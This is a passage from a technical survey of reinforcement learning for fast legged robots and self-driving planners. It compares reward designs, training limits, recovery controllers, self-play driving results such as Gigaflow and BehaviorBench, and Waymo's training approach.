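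On new terrain, a selection program tries the policies in turn, chooses the one with the highest return more and more often, and finds the best one within two minutes. Because it has to try the bolder policies to find out whether they fail, this method is acceptable for a robot that can fall over without much harm but would not be for a car in traffic.

Other methods change α from moment to moment, such as by lowering it near obstacles. Zhang and colleagues object that these rules need a visible sign of danger. Water currents and hidden obstacles may give no such sign, so two situations can produce similar sensor readings but turn out very differently. Their method predicts returns at many quantiles, from worst to best, and trains with many ways of weighting them rather than setting α. When the vehicle is in use, the method judges each action by the least favourable weighting in a permitted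 set. Zhang and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed tasks across several simulated environments and types of vehicle.

### Where uncertainty brings no caution

Randomized training cannot prepare a policy for a condition that the designers left out, such as the friction limit that the Tartu driving simulator lacked at first. If the real friction on the bend is 0.5, the limit is 7.0 metres per second, and the cautious policy that drives at 8.3 skids every time. Worst-case training has the same weakness, because it covers only the worst case in the simulator.

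Czechmanowski and colleagues saw the effect of such a gap on their real car. They trained one policy to control wheel acceleration and another to set wheel speed directly. Both earned about the same reward in simulation. On the track, the second policy often ran more than 20 centimetres over the boundary and could not complete ten laps without crashing. It had not learned to avoid abrupt commands because they did no harm in the simulator.

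Estimating uncertainty while driving only partly closes this gap. A network may flag an image unlike any in its training data, but it can't flag ice that doesn't show in the image.

Uncertainty also need not slow a policy if the penalty for crashing is small. On the bend with a penalty of 2.8, the best speed is 10.5 metres per second when friction is hidden, which is faster than when friction is known to be 1.0. The chance of high grip makes the extra speed worth trying. Worst-case training produces an even faster policy, which drives at the top speed of 11.3 and skids every time, because a guaranteed skid at that speed scores 8.5 points and the fastest safe speed scores 8.3.

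The Delft drones lost much more reward by crashing. A crash subtracted 10 points and ended the episode, and the policies for the 5-inch drone earned between 74 and 99 points on average in a simulated flight. A drone that crashed early therefore missed out on several times as many points as the penalty took away, which helps explain why uncertain physics made these policies slower. Ferede and colleagues did not vary the penalty, so their results do not show how much of the slowdown would remain if a crash lost the drone only a few points.

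## Fast legged robots: falls, joint limits and recovery controllers

Legged robots face the same uncertain physics that made racing drones and small cars slow down, and they can also damage themselves without hitting anything. A running robot can fall, overload a motor or push a joint past its limit, and a reward for speed discourages these failures only if they slow the robot down. Engineers therefore add many penalties to the reward, and some also set explicit limits during training or add a second controller for emergencies.

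### A reward for matching a commanded speed

A running policy usually follows commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, set by a person or a planning program. Its reward is highest when the robot matches those commands exactly. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained such a policy for MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot that weighs 9 kilograms and stands 30 centimetres tall. The policy set target positions for the robot's 12 joints 50 times a second. It learned with PPO from 92 days of simulated running, which took less than three hours of real time.

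When the researchers commanded speeds of up to 4 metres per second from the start, the robot only jittered in place, because it almost never moved fast enough to receive much reward. So they started with speeds of up to 1 metre per second and added faster ones as the robot succeeded. The table groups the reward's twelve terms by their main purpose.

| Purpose | What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
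| Task | Match with the commanded velocity, from 0 to 1 | +0.02 |
| Task | Match with the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +0.01 |
| Steady body | Vertical speed, squared | −0.04 |
| Steady body | Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.001 |
| Steady body | Error in body height, squared | −0.6 |
| Steady body | Tilt, squared | −0.002 |
| Hardware | Robot hits itself | −0.02 |
| Hardware | Joint goes past its limit | −0.2 |
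| Hardware | Joint torques, squared | −0.0000002 |
| Hardware | Joint accelerations, squared | −0.000000005 |
| Hardware | Changes of command, squared | −0.0002 |
| Stride | Time each foot spends in the air | +0.02 |

Of the 12 terms in the reward function, two reward the task, five protect the hardware, and five shape how the robot carries itself. Pushing a joint past its limit subtracts 0.2 points, more than six times the maximum task reward for one step. The torque penalty is much weaker. Running all 12 motors at their maximum of 17 newton-metres subtracts about 0.0007 points, or 2% of the maximum task reward.

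None of the twelve terms penalizes a fall directly. Designers often discourage falls by ending the episode when the robot's body or knees touch the ground, as Chane-Sane and colleagues note.

### The gait without the penalties

Margolis and colleagues added the penalties for height and tilt after seeing the robot sink and lean forward at high speed. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated robot only for moving forward at more than 1 metre per second and for using little torque. They then tried to turn the result into a clean trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, once by adding penalties and once by setting explicit limits.

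| Training | Speed reward | Contact by parts other than the feet | Slip speed of the feet | Mismatch with a trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and low torque only | 0.94 | 32% | 1.10 m/s | 50% |
| Penalties added, after nine rounds of tuning | 0.87 | 0% | 0.12 m/s | 3% |
| Three explicit limits added, one per round | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 m/s | 2.4% |

Under the first policy, the robot's shins and body hit the ground or each other, and its feet slid. This policy had the highest speed reward of the three, but a real robot moving this way would wear out or break.

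The penalties also interfered with one another. Making the penalty for body contact 100 times larger increased foot slip from 0.96 to 2.10 metres per second. Setting the slip penalty too high reduced the speed reward to 0.78.

### Speed records without fall rates

The Mini Cheetah reached 3.9 metres per second on a flat indoor floor and averaged 3.4 over 10 metres of uneven grass. Policies that had learned to infer quantities such as friction and motor strength from the last 15 observations averaged 3.8 metres per second on the real robot, while policies trained with domain randomization alone averaged 2.5. The benefit of information about the physics was much clearer here than with the Delft drones.

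Margolis and colleagues describe failures but do not count them. In one test, the robot tripped at high speed, flipped upside down and landed on its feet. They explain that recording many such trips on a real robot would be "unsafe and impractical".

By 2026 the fastest four-legged robot was the 36.5-kilogram BlackPanther2. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 11.65 metres per second outdoors and 13.2 on a treadmill, where an overhead tether was in place to catch it if it fell. The paper lists top outdoor speeds of 5.2 metres per second for Spot and 5.9 for Hound, two other robots trained with reinforcement learning, and 8.89 for the older hydraulic robot WildCat.

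Tao and colleagues give no fall or failure rate either. Such a rate would be hard to measure, because a team would need about 300 sprints without a fall to show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of its sprints. At its top outdoor speed, BlackPanther2 has about 2,500 joules of kinetic energy, 36 times as much as the Mini Cheetah at 3.9 metres per second, so a fall could also do far more damage.

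The designers trained the robot in two stages, with commands of up to 6 metres per second and then up to 12. For the second stage, they made the tilt penalty 20 times larger and dropped the separate penalty for body collisions. If the gravity vector in their formula has length 1, a lean of 10 degrees in that stage loses the robot 3 points a step, twice the most it can earn for matching its commands.

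Tighter, more accurate motor limits during training also produced a better policy, as AlphaStar's action cap did. An electric motor can deliver less torque as it spins faster, because its rotation uses up part of the available voltage. Tao and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator that ignored this, and it learned to rely on torque that real motors could not supply. In a more realistic simulator, that policy reached 11.0 metres per second, while the policy trained with accurate limits reached 12.4. The first policy's body also rocked 21% more.

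A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) identifies it as Tiangong Ultra. Its time was faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds and BlackPanther2's 11.67 seconds. The manufacturer Unitree claims a top speed of 12.66 metres per second for a prototype humanoid, according to TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026).

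The record-breaking robot slammed into a padded wall after the finish and threw sparks from its waist (Rojas, 2026, *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*). TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* calls stopping safely the biggest hurdle. Sprint times don't measure what happens after the finish line, so a team can win with a robot that cannot brake. BlackPanther2's outdoor test, by contrast, included a controlled slowdown.

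### Agile But Safe: a second policy for emergencies

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured failures as well as speed in *Agile But Safe*. They trained a Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, to run among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Their system has an agile policy that does most of the running, a network that predicts when this policy will fail, and a recovery policy that takes over when it does.

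The agile policy receives a goal position instead of a speed. Its largest rewards come from being at the goal in the last one or two seconds of an episode, so it can choose its own speed on the way. It also earns up to 10 points a step for running fast in roughly the right direction, and loses 100 for each step when its body or legs hit something.

The prediction network estimates a number called the reach-avoid value. Leaving aside a very slight discount, the value at each step is

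V(now) = max( ζ, min( l, V(next) ) ).

Here ζ is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise, and l is negative within half a metre of the goal and positive farther away. If a run ends 25 centimetres from the goal, where l is −0.6, then V is also −0.6 at that point. In a run without collisions, the formula gives every earlier step a value of −0.6 or lower. If the robot hits something on the way, V is 1 at that moment and positive at the steps leading up to it. A negative value therefore means the robot will arrive safely, and a positive one means it will collide or never arrive.

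He and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy. The network's inputs are the robot's motion, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles along 11 lines in front of the robot. Its predictions apply only to this policy, so a positive value means the agile policy is likely to fail, even if a better policy could succeed.

When the predicted value reaches −0.05, the recovery policy takes control. A program searches for the velocity that would bring the robot closest to the goal while keeping the prediction below −0.05, and the recovery policy matches that velocity as quickly as it can. It may drop the robot onto its knees to brake. The agile policy resumes once the prediction falls below −0.05 again.

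The researchers tested each version in 10,000 simulated runs with eight obstacles, packed more tightly than in most of the training. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last row is for a policy trained with a version of PPO that adjusts the weight on collisions to meet a limit.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
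| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy alone, speed reward halved | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| With the recovery switch | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| With the switch, speed reward halved | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
| Constrained training, no switch | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The switch removed about three-quarters of the collisions and made successful runs 13% slower. Halving the speed reward slowed the agile policy by about as much but left it with a 15.5% collision rate, so lower speed alone does not explain the drop in collisions with the switch.

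The switch did little to help the robot reach its goal, however. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell by 16 percentage points, but the share that timed out rose by 14. The robot often stopped safely in front of a cluster of obstacles and got stuck. Getting stuck is much better than crashing, but the average speeds exclude runs that timed out, so they understate how much the switch slows the robot.

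The benefit depended on how the researchers trained the prediction network. A collision is sudden and ζ gives no warning of it, so they relabelled the ten steps before each collision with values rising from −0.8 to 1. Without this change, the robot collided in 14.7% of runs even with the switch on. Changing the threshold from −0.05 to other values between −0.1 and −0.001 made little difference.

The complete system succeeded in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs on each of three real courses. It collided with an object in a dim corridor because the vision network missed it. In demonstrations, it also dodged a moving person, a swinging leg and a stroller. But the prediction network trained only on stationary obstacles, and the recovery policy trained only on commands of up to 1.5 metres per second, about the speed of a brisk walk. As He and colleagues warn, the robot may be hit by something moving faster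 than the recovery policy can move it.

### Two ways to train under limits

Engineers can also build limits into training. Chane-Sane and colleagues do this by ending the robot's future reward with a probability that grows with the violation. For each limit i, let c be the size of the violation and c_max a running average of the largest recent violations. The chance of termination at each step is

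δ = the largest value, over all limits, of p × min( c / c_max, 1 ),

where p is the highest probability the designers allow for that limit. On average, this multiplies all the reward still to come by 1 − δ. Suppose p is 0.25 and the robot exceeds a torque limit by half the recent maximum. It then loses 12.5% of its future reward at that step. If it continues for ten steps, or a fifth of a second, only about a quarter is left.

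For limits the robot should never break, such as those on body collisions and foot impacts, p is 1. For the others, including torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore early on. Losing future reward deters a robot only if that reward is positive, so *SoloParkour* (2024), which reuses the method, adds 0.5 to the reward for every step the robot survives and keeps each step's total reward from falling below zero.

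Kim and colleagues used constrained optimization instead. They told the training algorithm to maximize reward while keeping each kind of violation below a stated limit, such as 2.5% for excessive torque. The algorithm maximizes

J + Σ log( d − C ) / t,

where J is the expected return, C the expected total of one kind of violation and d its limit. As C approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the policy back. An untrained policy breaks most limits, so the algorithm starts with looser ones and tightens them as the policy improves.

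The constant t determines how large a safety margin the policy keeps. At the researchers' usual setting of 100, the simulated robot broke its joint-angle limits 1.5% of the time. At 10, it broke them 0.4% of the time but followed its commands less accurately. At 1,000, it broke them 2.3% of the time and also exceeded its limit on unwanted body motion.

| Method and test | Torque violations | Performance |
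|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic termination, simulation | 0.5% of the time | Reward of 682.9 |
| Constrained optimization (N-P3O), same simulation | 8% of the time | Reward of 593.2 |
| Probabilistic termination, real obstacle course | 0.5% of the time | 79.4% of obstacles crossed |
| Constrained optimization with logarithms, 25 minutes on a real robot outdoors | 0.2%, averaged over joints | Walked steadily on rough ground |

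In the only direct comparison, Chane-Sane and colleagues found that termination did better on both safety and reward than their own version of N-P3O, which does not use the logarithmic term. Kim and colleagues had found that a method closely related to N-P3O earned less reward than their logarithmic method and left less margin below the limits. Neither team compared termination with the logarithmic method.

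The percentages in the last two rows also measure different things. Chane-Sane and colleagues counted any moment when at least one joint exceeded its torque limit. Kim and colleagues averaged over 12 joints, so their 0.2% could mean that at least one joint was over its limit up to 2.4% of the time.

Kim and colleagues' policy, trained with limits, followed commands almost as accurately as a policy trained with twelve hand-tuned reward terms. With the same form of speed reward, its average command error was 0.367, compared with 0.359 for the hand-tuned policy, and it used slightly less torque. The same limits, with small adjustments for size and shape, also worked in simulation on seven robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms.

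The real obstacle course showed a trade-off between crossing obstacles and staying within torque limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a second policy that treated following the commanded speed as another limit. It crossed 90.6% of the obstacles but violated the torque limits 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the first policy. Most of the difference in crossings came from climbing stairs sideways. The second policy succeeded at this 85% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the first policy, which often did not attempt the climb.

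### Safety filters on humanoids

Limits applied during training cannot correct mistakes the policy makes later, so a safety layer is needed to do that. One kind, called a safety filter, changes each dangerous command as little as possible. Safety filters for humanoids often use control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a robot inside a safe region.

*SHIELD* (2025) adds such a filter to a learned walking controller on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter learns how the robot's actual motion differs from a simplified model, then adjusts the commands to keep the probability of hitting an obstacle low. In tests on the real robot, it avoided obstacles better than a standard filter that did not account for this uncertainty.

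*CBF-RL* (2025) argues that a robot with a permanent safety filter may never learn to behave safely by itself, and that solving the filter's optimization problem at every step can take too much computing power. Its method therefore uses the filter only during training, along with extra rewards for safe behavior. The trained policy climbed stairs on a real humanoid without the filter. The policy learns to limit its own actions, but the filter is no longer there to protect the robot in situations that training did not cover.

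A filter like SHIELD's prevents collisions and relies on the walking controller to keep the robot upright. Many wheeled robots can stop when something goes wrong, but a humanoid whose motors switch off in mid-stride will fall, possibly onto someone nearby. The humanoid's emergency response therefore also depends on a policy that can still balance.

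## Driving planners trained by self-play in simulation

Unlike a humanoid robot, a car can usually make an emergency stop without falling over, but it cannot observe what other drivers are about to do. Since 2025, several groups have trained driving planners, which decide where a self-driving car goes next, by letting copies of one policy drive most or all of the cars in a simulated town. The best known of these planners, Gigaflow, has driven only in simulation, where it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

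### How Gigaflow trains

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single network, trained with PPO, controls every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. Training uses no recordings of human driving. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The worlds are stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight artificial maps, and each driver has to reach randomly chosen points on its map.

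Most driving is uneventful, and the policy learns little from it. Before each update, the algorithm therefore discards every action whose advantage is smaller than 1% of the recent maximum. This removes about 80% of the data and concentrates training on moments when the choice of action mattered.

A driver earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint and loses C + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 3. In a crash at 10 metres per second, it therefore loses between 1 and 4 points, depending on C. In the Tartu project, C multiplies the whole penalty instead, so a driver with C = 0 loses no points in a crash at any speed.

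The designers capped red lights at 10 seconds because discounting can make running a long one more rewarding than waiting. With a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, waiting reduces the value of future reward by about 3% over 10 seconds and 18% over a minute. A driver with 4 points' worth of waypoints ahead would lose 0.13 points by waiting 10 seconds and 0.73 by waiting a minute. If the penalty for running a light is 0.5 points, it would get more reward by waiting at the 10-second light but running the one-minute light. The finished policy nevertheless waits at much longer lights. It reacts only to the current scene and has no memory of how long it has waited.

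Up to 5% of the simulated drivers were modified to occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% to sometimes brake hard for no reason. The other drivers received no signal identifying these cars. The algorithm learned only from the unmodified drivers, so the policy learned to allow for such behavior without copying it.

### Aggressiveness as an input

The MonoRace team took six drone policies to a competition so it could choose between faster and more reliable ones. Gigaflow offers a similar choice within one network. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws new reward weights for each driver and gives them to the network as inputs, a technique called reward conditioning. The same network controls drivers with a collision weight of 0.1 and drivers with a weight of 3, so it has to learn how each should drive. After training, an engineer can make the car more or less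 aggressive by changing the weights. Each driver observes only its own weights, so it has to be ready for other drivers to be cautious or reckless.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* to create three styles of driver for their benchmark, BehaviorBench. The table compares their settings with Gigaflow's.

| Setting | Gigaflow, range in training | Gigaflow, long-distance test | BehaviorBench, aggressive | BehaviorBench, normal | BehaviorBench, cautious |
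|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 0 to 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight for running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Weight for harsh acceleration | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Top speed for the final goal to count | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |

The normal and cautious drivers have the same collision weight, but the cautious driver is mainly slower and smoother. Among rule-based traffic, the aggressive driver collided most often, and the cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations.

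Sisask and colleagues, who also used reward conditioning in Tartu, checked which drivers crashed near the end of training. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, so a driver with a strong incentive to avoid collisions could still crash with a driver that had a weak one.

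### Three million kilometres among careful drivers

For the long-distance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car the highest collision weight. They also removed the random variation in how cars responded to commands, restored ordinary traffic lights and put 50 cars in each world. Each car made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. Vehicles appeared 10 centimetres larger on each side than they were, which added a safety margin, much as MonoRace's undersized gates did.

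Under these conditions, a car averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, before it hit something or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and that one estimate for San Francisco is a crash every 24,800 kilometres. But human drivers meet careless people, while the same careful policy controlled every car in the test. The simulated cars also averaged only about 20 km/h.

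The title of the Gigaflow paper calls this driving "robust", and the test supports that in a narrow sense, since the policy almost never has a crash that reduces its reward when everyone else drives as it does. The test doesn't show how the policy handles drivers who behave differently, or whether it obeys traffic rules that it can break without losing reward.

### Collisions with unfamiliar traffic

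BehaviorBench tests the first of these directly. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward that covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. They then tested it in 1,000 busy scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and another 1,000 chosen at random, and varied what controlled the other cars.

| Other cars | At-fault collisions, busy scenarios | At-fault collisions, random scenarios | Reached the goal, busy scenarios |
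|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 0.8% | 96.2% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 1.0% | 88.8% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 1.4% | 80.2% |
| Model that imitates humans | 4.6% | 1.7% | 81.5% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 2.1% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 9.5% | 63.7% |

The rule-based drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. In the busy scenarios, the policy caused 5 collisions when it drove among copies of itself, 40 among IDM drivers and 212 among replayed recordings of human drivers. The last figure probably overstates the danger, because a recorded car cannot brake or swerve in response when the policy does something the original driver did not.

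More training did not steadily reduce the policy's collisions with IDM traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved over 100 billion training steps, counting each car's steps separately. Its collision rate with copies of itself stayed near zero, while its rate with IDM traffic was about ten times as high. A second policy's reward added terms for comfort and lane position and made the base collision penalty six times as large. That policy showed the same pattern with a wider gap. The heavier penalty was therefore not enough to make self-play safe around unfamiliar traffic, though its own effect is hard to isolate because the other terms changed too.

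The policy collided more than six times as often with cautious drivers as with aggressive ones, probably because the aggressive drivers behave more like the copies it trained with. Aggressive drivers have a low collision weight and no comfort penalty, so their reward resembles the one the policy and its copies trained on. Cautious drivers brake and yield where a copy would have kept going.

Game theory gives a reason to expect this weakness. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes came in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or variants of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent. In driving, however, both drivers want to avoid a crash and need compatible habits to avoid it. Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both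 move to their right or both to their left. A population of copies can settle on either habit and have no accidents with each other, but crash when they meet a driver with the other habit.

Gigaflow's varied and erratic drivers are meant to prevent this, and the policy did well in two outside tests with IDM traffic. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each collision and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way. On nuPlan, a similar benchmark, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they blamed the policy for none of them. These judgements of fault are the developers' own, and the scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds.

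The better of the two Tartu policies also trained with reward conditioning, yet it collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, about five times Gigaflow's rate. Reward conditioning alone therefore does not explain Gigaflow's record. Scale may account for much of the difference, since the Tartu policy had a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years' worth of driving rather than 9,500.

Distelzweig and colleagues tried a less demanding remedy. Their combined planner uses a rule-based planner as long as one of its 15 candidate paths is acceptable. Otherwise, it simulates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and takes the best. In the busy scenarios with IDM traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the share of trips that reached the goal also fell, from 80.2% to 66.7%. With replayed human traffic, the combined planner still caused collisions in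 14.6% of scenarios.

### Traffic rules with and without a penalty

The Tartu policies, which earned nothing for obeying stop signs, stopped mainly when another car was coming. Sisask and colleagues also tested whether the policy used the lines painted at stop and yield signs. In 63 scenarios, one car approached from a main road and another from a side road with a line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases despite having priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The copies had learned to avoid one another in a way that had little to do with the legal right of way, whereas a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

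The policy also behaved inconsistently at crosswalks. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision, but it could frighten them and would be dangerous if they stepped back.

The policy also learned to follow other rules without a specific penalty for breaking them. In 127 of 128 scenarios, it moved into the correct lane before turning. The route and the collision penalty probably explain this, since turning across another lane risks a crash. A policy can evidently learn a rule through self-play when breaking it often leads to a collision.

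Running a red light carried a penalty, but the policy sometimes avoided it. The simulator represents a traffic light as a colored line across the lane that enters the junction. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator. In about 18 of them, the car pulled into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and lost no points. All the reward weights were at their highest training values, so a low red-light weight cannot explain this behavior. The policy exploited a gap between the traffic rule and the designers' description of it, as GT Sophy did when it rammed cars in ways that the definition of a blameworthy collision didn't cover.

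The other 92 or so violations were less serious. The car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as an offence, but the training simulator did not. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

Gigaflow's policy rarely broke either rule in CARLA. On one set of long routes, the better Tartu policy ran stop signs about 20 times as often as Gigaflow's. It is unclear whether Gigaflow's policy learned to stop without a penalty for running stop signs, because the main text mentions such a penalty but the published formula penalizes only running red lights. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and could not resolve it.

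### What planner scores measure

In *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a simulator developed at the company Applied Intuition penalizes red-light violations and requires cars to stay below a set speed for some time at stop signs. It also adds IDM drivers, jaywalkers, construction zones and groups of crashed cars to self-play. The resulting planner scored highest in the paper's comparison on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios.

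| Planner | Overall score | Score for avoiding at-fault collisions | Score for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 94.19 | 99.02 | 92.91 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.13 | 97.90 | 90.26 |
| Recorded human path | 82.05 | 85.69 | 99.32 |
| BehaviorBench's simple-reward policy | 67.24 | 91.46 | 92.26 |

TerraZero also has the highest score on InterPlan, a smaller set of unusual situations such as accident sites. It makes slightly less progress than Gigaflow and avoids slightly more collisions, but their overall scores differ by only 0.4 points.

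A high score on Val14 is limited evidence of robustness. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the scoring ignores red lights, so a high score doesn't show whether TerraZero's penalty for running them worked. The other cars are IDM drivers, which were also used in TerraZero's training. The rule-based planner gets within about two points of the top score by following its lane and checking for collisions. The recorded human path scores much lower, largely because the simulated traffic moves differently from the real traffic and conflicts with that path.

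### Slower collisions with a camera-based planner

The planners above all receive the positions of nearby objects directly, but Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained one that works from camera images. They first trained a teacher policy in Gigaflow's style, using exact positions. A second network then drove every car from simplified computer-drawn images and learned to match the paths the teacher would have taken. To prepare this network for real photographs, they retrained only the part that processes images.

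This planner and one with the same design that had learned by imitating human drivers both drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs. The self-play planner scored slightly higher overall, 38.5 to 35.7, and its average speed at collision was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation-trained planner. A crash at the lower speed involves about a seventh of the kinetic energy.

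The self-play planner's caution lowered its score in the hardest scenarios, where other cars try to cause a collision. It scored 21.6, while the imitator scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitator tended to drive fast and often escaped the attackers that way, while the self-play planner yielded to them and got stuck. The faster style therefore scored higher, even though it is more dangerous when it fails.

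Speed at collision does not measure how often a planner collides. In NAVSIM, a separate test on recorded scenes, the self-play planner avoided at-fault collisions better than the imitator when the researchers shifted the car from its normal path (93.7 to 90.2), but it made less progress. A simpler version of the self-play planner, which proposes only one path at a time, was worse at avoiding at-fault collisions than its imitation-trained counterpart from ordinary starting positions (90.2 to 96.1).

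### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Adding human data is one way to give a self-play policy the habits that other road users expect. Human-Regularized PPO does this by maximizing

J(π) − λ D(π, human),

where J is the expected return, D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of a model fitted to recordings of people, and λ sets how much that distance matters. With λ at zero, this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ, the policy simply imitates. DeepMind used a similar penalty to keep AlphaStar close to human play.

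*SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small set of demonstrations with a large model of human traffic, which rewards the policy for acting as a person might. It warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also combine self-play with a small amount of human data. Sisask and colleagues see this as a way to teach rules that are hard to write as rewards. For example, they have not found a general formula for deciding whether a car yielded properly at a line.

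Wu and colleagues object that training on human data keeps the policy close to recorded driving, which includes few dangerous situations. Rowe and colleagues trained without human driving paths but expect the best real-world planners to combine self-play with human data.

Human-like driving is also not always safe. In BehaviorBench's busy scenarios with replayed human drivers, the model that imitates people caused collisions in 8.7% of runs and the self-play policy in 21.2%, though the imitator reached its goal less often. With IDM drivers, the imitator caused collisions in 14.3% of runs and the self-play policy in 4.0%. The imitator, too, was safer among drivers like those it had learned from.

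## Robotaxis made more assertive on public roads

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. For years these cars had a reputation for extreme caution, but in 2025 the company deliberately made them more assertive. This change affected real drivers, pedestrians and police officers, whereas the self-play planners drove in simulators.

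### How Waymo trains its cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the company's training in general terms. Waymo starts with one large model that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. It adapts this model to drive, to simulate traffic and to judge how well the car drove. The adapted models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy them. On the road, a separate validation layer checks each path the driving model proposes.

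Waymo trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in the simulator and also uses records of its fleet's real trips. The judging model flags poor driving in those records, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case for the driving model to learn from. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves.

The account does not specify how much of the training is reinforcement learning or what the system is rewarded for. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how likely a crash must be before Waymo's reward function scores staying parked above driving, a calculation Knox and colleagues did for published reward functions.

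### What reinforcement learning added to imitation

Waymo's older research is more specific. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, trained planners on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their method maximizes

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human driver's action,

so the policy gains both by earning reward and by making the human's choices more likely. The reward consisted only of penalties. A car lost up to 1 point a step for coming within a metre of another vehicle, and up to 2 points for being less than a metre inside the edge of the road or beyond it. It earned nothing for making progress or obeying traffic rules, which it had to pick up from the human examples.

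The researchers tested the planners on ten-second recordings of real traffic. A drive counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. All four planners in the table trained on the 10% of recordings that a separate model had rated most likely to produce a collision or near miss.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, compared with the human |
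|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

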